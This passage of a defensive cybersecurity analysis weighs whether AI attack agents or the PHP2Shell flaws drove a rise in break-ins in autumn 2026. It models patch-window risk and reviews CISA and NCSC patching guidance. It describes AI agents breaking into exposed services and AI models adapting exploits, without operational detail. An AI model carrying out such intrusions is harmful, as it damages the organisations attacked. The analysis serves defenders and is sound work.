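If agents caused the rise, it should have begun after the frameworks spread in the summer, and it should have reached many countries and industries. Most of the extra break-ins should have come through exposed services with familiar weaknesses, and investigators should have found traces of the frameworks in many of those break-ins.

The timing fits fairly well. ARTEX came out in July, the FBI dates its criminal use to August at the latest, the NCSC puts the start of the British rise in September, and most security firms saw their increase in October. Rapid7 is an exception. Its 41% rise built up over the year, so part of it must have come before ARTEX.

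The attack methods are also consistent with a rise in attacks by AI agents, although they would fit a rise in ordinary scripted attacks too. The NCSC and CISA have better evidence than timing or methods, since both found the frameworks in actual incidents. Neither their warnings nor the Reuters survey includes the share of cases that involved agents.

Suppose a firm's monthly cases rise from 100 to 160. If investigators find that agents carried out 10 of the 160, agents account for at most a sixth of the increase. If they find that agents carried out 70, agents could account for all of it, unless some of those attackers would have broken in anyway with older tools. This calculation leaves out break-ins by ordinary scanners that used AI-written exploits.

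#### The October vulnerabilities

Many serious vulnerabilities emerged in October. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that 70% of websites depend on PHP and that the flaws could let an attacker control a web server without a password. European governments took websites offline on 21 October because of the flaws.

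If these flaws caused the rise, break-ins should have jumped in the last third of October, mainly on servers that run PHP. To raise a firm's October total by 60% on their own, the flaws would have had to push its cases to 2.7 times the normal rate from 21 October to the end of the month. That is possible, and Sygnia's flood of calls on 29 October fits it.

But Japan's 830 reports had all arrived by 16 October, and the British rise began in September with attacks that mostly relied on weak passwords and poor maintenance. PHP2Shell therefore can't explain the start of the rise, though it may have made late October much worse.

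Past experience also suggests that a few flaws rarely dominate such totals. According to CPO Magazine, three vulnerabilities led to 29 (7%) of the 429 incidents the NCSC handled in the year to August 2025, even though attackers were exploiting serious flaws in Microsoft, Fortinet and Ivanti products that year.

Researchers found the PHP2Shell flaws with AI's help, so AI would have contributed to any break-ins that used PHP2Shell. But those break-ins would not be evidence that AI agents were carrying out attacks.

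#### Targeted attacks

The October figures also include attacks on victims chosen in advance. The theft of about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance took months of preparation, so it is little evidence of the danger to any given exposed host. A rise in such attacks would mainly add serious cases at large or politically important organisations.

Rapid7 saw the opposite, with more minor intrusions but no increase in severe ones. Targeted attacks probably explain little of the rise that firms like Rapid7 saw, but they could explain more of what CISA and the FBI describe, because government agencies and critical infrastructure attract hostile states. Targeted and opportunistic attacks are hard to separate, since Martin reports that even state-linked attackers often got in through exposed applications whose owners had not installed available patches.

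#### Counting the same victims more than once

One break-in can appear in several companies' figures, because a victim may call its security supplier, its insurer and a specialist investigator. This double counting inflates every year's total, but it raises the growth rate only if victims start contacting more firms.

In October, victims had a reason to call more than one firm, because the first might be full. Suppose that in a normal month 100 victims each call one firm. If the number of victims rises to 150 and half of them have to call a second firm, firms receive 225 calls in total. Calls have then risen by 125%, although break-ins have risen by only 50%.

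If this explanation is right, requests for help should have grown faster than completed cases, and they mostly did. Requests to Wiz tripled, while incidents at Kroll, LevelBlue, Rapid7 and Booz Allen rose by 27% to 72%. It explains GuidePoint's fivefold increase less well, because those calls came from regular customers, who are less likely to call several firms looking for one with spare staff. It can't explain the rise in incidents at firms that counted only the cases they took on.

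#### Greater alertness

People who have heard about a wave of attacks check their own systems more closely. The NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations about the PHP flaws alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Some recipients must have found intrusions they would otherwise have missed, or called in investigators when there had been no break-in.

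Alertness should raise the number of minor cases and false alarms much more than the number of severe ones, because victims notice locked files or a website outage without being warned. Rapid7's figures fit that pattern. Alertness is a weaker explanation for the early part of the rise, because the PHP alerts went out after Japan's reports had arrived, and the FBI did not warn about ARTEX until 13 November.

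The dates of the break-ins would help test whether companies were only looking harder. If they were, investigators should have found many intrusions that had started months before. If attacks had increased, most of the new cases should have started in September or October. Reuters's figures, however, record when firms handled the incidents, not when the attackers got in.

#### The firms' commercial interest

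Nearly all the companies in the survey profit when other companies worry about attacks, and news that investigators are too busy to take new clients gives potential clients a reason to sign a contract in advance. Firms that see a dramatic increase also have more reason to publish their figures than firms that don't.

Commercial interest probably led security companies to exaggerate the increase, but it is a poor explanation for the increase itself. Japan's privacy regulator has no security products to sell. If salesmanship had produced the whole rise, companies with similar interests should have reported similar increases, but Sophos and Huntress said their incident counts were flat. Rapid7's vice-president Christiaan Beek reported a 41% rise but warned against the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders.

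Break-ins very probably increased in autumn 2026, and agents probably caused a substantial part of the increase. Agents explain the September start, the spread across countries and the reliance on weak passwords better than the October flaws do. Government investigators also found agents operating inside victims' systems. The median rise of 41% to 63% among the security firms may not accurately measure the size of the effect, because it also includes new customers and the consequences of PHP2Shell.

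### More break-ins with little more traffic

Check Point's count of attacks per organisation rose by 32% in the year to October, which makes the security firms' figures less surprising. If each attack had been as likely to succeed as before, break-ins would also have risen by 32%. Rapid7's 41% rise would require the chance of success to increase by only 7%, Kroll's 72% would require an increase of 30%, and Sygnia's threefold increase would require the chance to more than double. The companies have different customers and count different events, so these comparisons are rough, but they show that a modest improvement in attackers' success rate is enough to explain most of the reported rises.

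The change from September to October is harder to explain by attack volume, because Check Point's count of attacks fell by 9%. For a firm whose cases rose by half over the same month, the chance of an attack succeeding would have had to rise by about 65%.

Agents could raise it that much by trying only the attacks that suit each organisation, such as going through a test server left open at one and using a reused password at another. CISA described this kind of change when it remarked on a greater variety of attack routes.

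The PaperCut campaign shows how little traffic a damaging campaign needs. Its agents compromised 440 installations. If each had taken 1,000 sessions, the campaign would have produced 440,000 malicious sessions, about as many as GreyNoise's sensors logged every 35 minutes in late 2025.

Organisations under attack can still receive heavy traffic, as ConnectWise's customers did. The NCSC warned that the volume, intensity and duration of automated attacks could overwhelm organisations, and some services had already become unavailable.

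### The flat firms and the level severe cases

The flat incident counts from Sophos and Huntress are evidence against a general doubling of break-ins. Both firms monitor customers' computers continuously, so their counts may have stayed flat because they stopped more attacks before these became incidents. But Arctic Wolf and eSentire sell similar monitoring, and they reported rises of around two-thirds. The results may differ because the firms serve different kinds of customers, define incidents differently, or gained or lost different numbers of customers.

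Sophos's incident count stayed flat, but its billable hours rose by 23%. If those hours came from the same kind of cases as the count, the average incident took 23% longer. Attackers may have reached more machines in each victim's network, or investigators may have spent longer checking for agents. A count of incidents wouldn't show either change.

The extra incidents at Rapid7 were minor. As an illustration, if 10 of every 100 incidents in October 2025 had been severe, a 41% rise in total incidents with no change in the number of severe ones would have increased minor incidents from 90 to 131, or 46%. The severe share would have fallen from 10% to 7%. The overall risk of a break-in would have grown without any change in the risk of a severe one.

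Agents could well produce this pattern. In the PaperCut campaign, agents took control of the whole Windows network at only about 3% of the organisations they broke into. Low-cost automation helps most with breaking in, and many of the new victims may be small organisations with little worth stealing.

Attackers may also have more victims than they can handle. Sygnia's chief executive said that when an American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. That fits the limit on cybercrime that Hughes and colleagues described.

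A level number of severe cases in October is therefore only weak evidence that they won't rise in the following months. A criminal who gained access in October may not use it until later, or may sell it to someone else, and a resulting ransomware attack in January would be counted in January's figures. Severe cases should rise over the winter if October's minor break-ins were the early stage of more serious ones. If they stay level, most of the extra intrusions probably did not lead to serious attacks.

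## What a higher rate means for patch timelines

After a rise in break-ins, security agencies usually advise system owners to install patches faster. How much faster depends on what attackers have changed. They may start exploiting a flaw sooner after its disclosure, or they may attack more often once they have started. Both changes add risk during the patch window, the time from a flaw's disclosure until a system's owner installs the patch.

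### Sooner or more often

Suppose a software company discloses a flaw and releases the fix on the same day. If attackers take *d* days to start exploiting the flaw, owners have a head start of *d* days. An owner who installs the fix after *T* days gives attackers *T* − *d* days to break in. If they succeed at a constant rate of *h* per day, the risk of a break-in before the fix is

risk = 1 − exp(−*h* × max(0, *T* − *d*))

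Let *h* be the daily rate at which hosts with a particular flaw are compromised through it. This rate counts only hosts that have the flaw, so it is much higher than the flaw's contribution to an average host's rate. A host gets through *n* days of attacks uncompromised with probability exp(−*hn*). The "max" sets the risk to zero for owners who patch before attacks begin.

The table uses an invented rate of 0.02 a day, and then doubles it.

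| Patch window | Five-day head start, *h* = 0.02 | No head start, *h* = 0.02 | No head start, *h* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| 7 days | 4% | 13% | 24% |
| 14 days | 16% | 24% | 43% |
| 60 days | 67% | 70% | 91% |

An owner who patches in 14 days faces a risk of 16% with the head start and 24% without it. If the rate also doubles, the risk is 43%, and the owner has to patch in 7 days to bring it back to 24%.

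Losing the head start matters most to owners who patch before it ends. For an owner who patches in three days, the risk of a break-in rises from zero to 6%. A break-in was already likely for an owner who takes 60 days, so losing the head start adds only three percentage points to the risk, while doubling the attack rate adds 21.

The rise in autumn 2026 was probably smaller than a doubling. Without a head start, an owner can cancel out a rise in *h* by dividing the patch window by the same factor. To offset a rise of 41% to 63%, the range of the security firms' medians, an owner would have to shorten a 14-day window to between 8.6 and 9.9 days. That calculation holds only if the extra break-ins came through unpatched flaws, and many probably didn't.

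The formula assumes a constant rate, but attacks on a new flaw usually surge and then fade. If half of the attacks expected over the fortnight came in the first two days, a system patched on day seven would face a risk of 18% instead of 13%.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so that each one gives the attacker a fresh chance. But repeating an exploit that doesn't work on a server gives the attacker no new chance. Suppose an exploit works on only a quarter of the hosts with the flaw, and attackers compromise those at a rate of 0.08 a day, so the initial average across all hosts with the flaw is still 0.02. The average risk over 14 days is then 17%, and doubling the attempts raises it only to 22%. More copies of the same attack therefore add less risk than the formula implies. Agents that adapt the exploit to each server could add more, because they might also compromise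 the other three-quarters.

### How soon attacks start

Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. The best-known figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which put the 2025 average at minus seven days, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*.

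The average time from disclosure to first attack can be negative even when most first attacks come after disclosure. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws three days after disclosure, and a tenth flaw 97 days before. The average is minus seven days, although owners had three days to patch nine of the ten flaws before the first attack.

Other timing data are just as skewed. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the mean time before CISA lists a flaw as exploited falls from 61 days to 28.5, while the median falls from 8.5 days to 5. A few slow cases raise Rapid7's mean, just as a few very early attacks can lower Mandiant's.

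The first attack may also have had a single, chosen victim. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) takes its metrics from investigations of targeted attacks. If spies use an unknown flaw against ten companies, the flaw's time to exploit is negative, but the risk to a random exposed host has hardly changed.

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average happened before AI agents could have contributed much. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and Mandiant had already put it at five days for 2023. If the figures are comparable, 58 days of the 70-day fall had occurred by 2023.

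VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, has a broader collection. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds 495 from January to June 2026.

| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day the CVE was published | 29% | 23% |
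| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

The share exploited by publication day fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, slightly below the 23.6% that Garrity gives for 2024, so these data show no steady move towards earlier attacks. In both periods, attackers had exploited about 38% of the flaws within a month of publication, so the median flaw took longer than a month.

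The second row is more worrying for owners, because it covers the flaws where fast patching makes the most difference. VulnCheck counted 75 of them in six months, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI-written exploits could explain the increase, since models can now turn a published fix into an attack. Better detection by the companies that report exploitation could also explain it.

AI has also found many flaws that attackers do not appear to have exploited so far. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding vulnerabilities with AI. Attackers are known to have exploited only one of the 126 published CVEs that VulnCheck traced to the project.

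Defenders now have almost no time to patch the flaws that most attract attackers before attacks begin. AWS saw attempts to exploit React2Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. But attacks could come this early without agents too. Cloudflare traced the first attempt to exploit Log4Shell to nine days before its disclosure in 2021.

### The several start dates of PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell, the pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, shows how much the head start depends on what counts as an attack. The PHP project released fixes on 21 October 2026, but Amazon's honeypots had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days earlier, from an address belonging to a commercial anonymisation network. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them.

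Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that a user of the Hacker News forum leaked some of the details on 20 October, and that several attackers were trying exploits by the early hours of the next day. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

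Successful attacks were much rarer. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CrowdStrike had seen none by 23 October. Three days later, the security company Dream Research described a campaign that had taken full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP.

The head start was therefore minus four days if a single attempt counts, about minus half a day if the start of wider attacks counts, and up to five days if only a confirmed break-in counts. The last figure is closest to *d* in the formula, though attackers may have succeeded earlier without anyone reporting it.

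Attackers had so little success because an exploit has to match the server's version of PHP, its extensions and the application it runs. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that the best AI models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models Hacktron tested failed. Criminals who rely on open models may catch up within months. The compromise rate could then rise long after the first surge of attempts has faded, which is the opposite of the usual pattern.

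PHP2Shell is also a weaker explanation for the security firms' busy October because so few compromises were confirmed. Most of the worried callers it brought them had probably not been compromised.

### Surges before disclosure

Owners may sometimes get a warning before a flaw becomes public. In 2025 GreyNoise examined 216 surges in traffic aimed at the products of eight companies that make firewalls, remote-access systems and similar devices. After 80% of the surges, a new flaw in the same company's products became public within six weeks, and after half, within three. Attackers may have been listing devices to attack later or already testing the flaw.

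The other 20% of surges were not followed by a disclosure within six weeks. Some of the 80% could also be coincidences, because these companies disclose flaws often. If a company disclosed one every four weeks on average, at random times, 78% of six-week periods would contain at least one. A fair test would compare the weeks after a surge with ordinary weeks for the same company.

Even when an alarm is correct, the owner doesn't know which flaw is coming and has no patch to install. The owner can use the time to restrict access to the device, save its logs and arrange for someone to be available. Those steps are easy enough to be worth taking even if a few alarms turn out to be false, but most owners would not find it worthwhile to switch off a company's remote access for six weeks.

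### How fast owners patch

Verizon's annual breach report found that organisations completely fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Tenable (2026), which sells software for finding such flaws. A complete fix is a strict standard, since one forgotten server is enough to fail it, but an attacker needs only one server.

Many owners were unprepared for PHP2Shell. On 23 October, two days after the fixes, Censys still counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable PHP installations, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of installations were running versions without active support. The PHP team made special fixes for some unsupported versions, but not for 7.3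 or earlier, so owners running those versions had to upgrade, which can break an old website.

Later counts of vulnerable PHP servers may make patching look faster than it was. Many administrators responded to the news by hiding their version number, which removes a server from these counts without patching it. The counts can also make patching look slower, because some Linux distributions add a fix without changing the version number that scanners read.

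Shorter deadlines help only the owners who meet them. Suppose 70% of hosts are patched in 14 days and the rest take a year. With no head start and a rate of 0.02 per host per day, attackers would break into 47% of the hosts before their owners patched them. Cutting the first group's window to three days would reduce that to 34%. Getting half of the slow group to patch in 14 days would reduce it to 36% without asking anything more of the first group.

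### CISA's three-day deadlines

American civilian agencies have the most detailed rules. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a Binding Operational Directive issued on 10 June, is compulsory for the civilian departments and agencies of the executive branch. It exempts national security systems and some systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. CISA acted because attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. This is a forecast, and CISA doesn't claim to have measured such an effect.

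The directive combines and revises two earlier ones (CISA, 2026). The first, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on exposed systems. The second, from 2021, created CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and, according to Automox, usually gave agencies about two weeks to fix each one. The new deadlines depend on whether anyone on the internet can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether it would give them total or partial control.

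CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table.

| Automated attack possible? | Control gained | Exposed, in catalogue | Exposed, not in catalogue | Not exposed, in catalogue | Not exposed, not in catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total | 3 days and check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days and check for intruders | 60 days |
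| Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Total | 3 days and check for intruders | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The directive therefore speeds up some patches and delays others. An agency can leave some flaws on internal systems until the next major upgrade, which gives its staff more time for the urgent ones. The deadline may also be extended if the agency removes a system from the internet, or shortened if attackers start exploiting the flaw.

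Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules compulsory from the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Other contractors must comply only if their contracts require it, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that agencies must review those contracts.

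CISA set some three-day deadlines before December. It added the PHP flaws to its catalogue on 26 October and told agencies to patch and check for intruders by 29 October. The fixes had come out on 21 October, so an agency that patched on the last day had a patch window of eight days. At a rate of 0.02 a day with no head start, the risk over that window is 15%, compared with 6% over three days. Agencies could have patched sooner, and CISA had urged them to do so on the day the fixes came out.

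Checking for intruders takes more work than patching. Under CISA's guidance, staff should work out which systems are affected within two hours of a flaw being listed, and save the contents of memory and other short-lived evidence before patching. By the end of the third day, they should have a report on what any intruder did. A small agency may struggle to do all this for several flaws at once.

The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people could mistake them for a standard every organisation should meet. It also notes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch.

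Agencies may also lack the information they need to determine the right deadline. CISA says it publishes ratings of automation and control for every CVE, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found them for only 45.8%. VulnCheck sells its own ratings, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. FedRAMP deals with missing information by requiring cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

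That assumption is sensible now that AI can change which flaws attackers can exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* recounts that researchers knew about some of the problems behind PHP2Shell in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. A researcher at Wiz said that an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". An agency that put off patching such a flaw until its next upgrade would need to notice when the flaw's rating changed.

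### What the NCSC advises

Britain's NCSC sets no equivalent legal deadline, but in 2024 it advised organisations to update internet-facing systems within five days and internal ones within 14. Cyber Essentials, the certification scheme it recommends, has long required members to install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days. For PHP2Shell, the agency told organisations to update at once or take their systems offline until they could, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*.

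CISA's directive is stricter than the NCSC's 2024 advice for the most dangerous flaws and more lenient for many others. An American agency can wait 60 days to patch an exposed flaw if attackers can't automate the exploit, would gain only partial control and aren't known to have used it. The NCSC's advice allows five days for the same flaw. An organisation with enough staff gains from patching everything quickly, but one that can't keep up would do better to follow CISA's order of priorities than to miss deadlines for the most dangerous flaws as often as for the rest.

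The NCSC's newer advice on agentic attacks puts less weight on patching. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes eight measures published on 24 November, one of which is fixing flaws and bad configurations. The list starts with finding out what the organisation has exposed and closing off as much of it as possible.

### The cost of hurrying

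Testing a patch first makes it less likely to break the system but gives attackers more time. Suppose that skipping two days of testing adds a 5% chance of an outage, and that a break-in would cost 20 times as much as an outage. At a compromise rate of 0.02 a day, waiting two days adds about a 4% risk of a break-in, an expected loss of 0.8 times the cost of an outage. Skipping the tests adds an expected loss of only 0.05 times that cost, so the owner should patch at once.

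When attacks are rare, however, testing the patch first is better. At 0.0005 break-ins a day, the expected harm from waiting is equivalent to only 0.02 outages. The break-even rate in this example is 0.00125 a day, or one break-in for every 800 days of exposure. If the rate doubles, some flaws will rise above break-even, but for most the better choice will stay the same. A higher attack rate is therefore a reason to patch more flaws urgently, but not all of them.

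Faulty updates can do great damage. In July 2024 an automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Installing an update on a few machines first, and keeping a way to undo it, avoids most of that danger and delays the full rollout by only a few hours.

Most of the reported disruption from PHP2Shell came from owners taking their own sites offline. Britain took down 32 government services, largely as a precaution, and French public bodies and the University of Vienna also closed sites. Attackers had so little success in the first days that some of these closures were probably unnecessary. But the owners couldn't have known that on 21 October, and a few hours offline does less harm than losing control of a server.

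Owners can sometimes gain time to patch by blocking attacks before they reach the server. Cloudflare switched on filters for PHP2Shell about nine hours before the official disclosure. Filters lower *h* but don't remove the flaw, and attackers soon began varying their requests to get past them. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that CISA thought a filter might provide "some protection" but told owners who couldn't patch to take their systems offline.

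### What patches cannot fix

Even an owner who installs every fix immediately is at risk if attacks start before disclosure. If they start four days before, *d* is −4, and an owner with a patch window of zero still has four days of exposure. At 0.02 a day, that would be a risk of 8%. The real risk to an arbitrary host is usually much lower, because few attackers know about the flaw at that stage.

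The danger is greater for hosts that skilled attackers want. SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* reports that in the first week of October 2026, an attacker combined three flaws to break into a fully patched Ivanti remote-access device. Ivanti had fixed only two of the flaws when the break-in became public on 13 October. The intrusion looks targeted, but others soon followed, and one company's honeypots recorded 108 attempts from 50 addresses.

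CISA then set separate deadlines for three flaws used in the same attack. Agencies had three days to fix the first flaw in October. According to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026), CISA listed the other two on 30 October, with deadlines of three and 14 days. A longer deadline for one flaw is reasonable if fixing another already stops the attack. But attackers can often replace a patched flaw with a different one, so agencies shouldn't treat the 14-day flaw as harmless.

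Ransomware gangs also use unknown flaws. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks came to light because someone was already exploiting them. There were few of these vulnerabilities, and attackers may have reached many victims only after fixes came out, so faster patching could still have helped.

Weak passwords and careless configurations are a bigger gap. They have no CVE, no disclosure date and no patch, so CISA's deadlines don't apply to them. The FortiGate attacker got in with reused passwords, and the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn also relied mainly on such weaknesses.

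Such a weakness can stay open for years, so even a low attack rate is dangerous. At a rate of 0.0005 a day, one-fortieth of the rate in the earlier examples, the risk over a year is 17%. That is slightly more than the 16% risk from a serious flaw that the owner patches in 14 days with a five-day head start on attackers. If agents double the rate at which attackers find such weaknesses, the yearly risk rises to 31%, and no patch deadline would reduce it.

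Patching is still at least as important as before. The PaperCut agents broke in through software flaws, and the NCSC's review of the year to August found that attackers often used vulnerabilities that had patches. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in that review started with attacks on public applications, attacks on remote services, phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. Patching can prevent some of the first two but does little about the others.

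### Exposure, logins and automatic updates

| Measure | New flaw with a patch | Flaw attacked before a patch exists | Weak or stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the service from the internet | Blocks direct attacks | Blocks direct attacks | Blocks direct logins |
| Require a second login step | Helps only if the attack needs a login | Helps only if the attack needs a login | Blocks most attempts |
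| Install updates automatically | Shortens the patch window | No effect until the patch arrives | No effect |

Taking a system off the public internet protects against the widest range of opportunistic attacks, because it works whether or not anyone knows about the weakness. It brings the compromise rate from direct attacks close to zero, though an intruder already inside the network can still reach the system. Many management pages and test servers don't need to be public.

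The directive also gives owners more time to fix flaws in systems they remove from the internet. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that removal can extend the deadline for 76.7% of a system's flaws. CISA's table would extend it for every flaw outside the catalogue, so Tenable is probably counting a narrower group, such as flaws that can then wait for the next upgrade.

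A public website has to stay public, however, and staff who work from home need a way into the company's network. Companies often put internal services behind a single remote-access device, which leaves one exposed host to defend instead of dozens. But that host becomes very valuable to attackers, as the Ivanti case showed, so it needs faster patches and closer monitoring than anything else the company owns.

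A second login step, such as a code or a physical key, is the best direct defense against password guessing, and it would probably have stopped most of the FortiGate break-ins. It does nothing against PHP2Shell, which needs no login. It also can't lock out an attacker who has already stolen the token that keeps a user logged in, so owners who find an intruder have to cancel old sessions as well as change passwords.

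Automatic updates are most useful to small organisations, where nobody may be reading security announcements. They could cut a patch window from months to days without extra work for the owner. They can't help once a maker has stopped supporting its software, and a home router or an old website may never receive another fix. techUK, summarising the NCSC's annual review, says that automated repairs will help, but that AI can now find flaws faster than people can patch them one at a time, so in the long term software makers need to prevent whole classes of flaw.

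For most small organisations, the sensible order is to stop exposing systems that don't need to be reachable from the internet, add a second login step to the rest, and then turn on automatic updates. Once done, the first two need only occasional checks, whereas a three-day patch deadline requires someone to be ready every week.

The NCSC also suggests measures aimed specifically at agents. Error messages should reveal nothing that would help an agent plan its next step. Request limits slow down password guessing, and fake credentials can waste an agent's time while alerting the owner. Each visit costs an attacker around $1, which is a reason to give up on a host that uses up the budget. These measures may become less effective as models get cheaper, but removing a service from the internet will still work however little an attempt costs.
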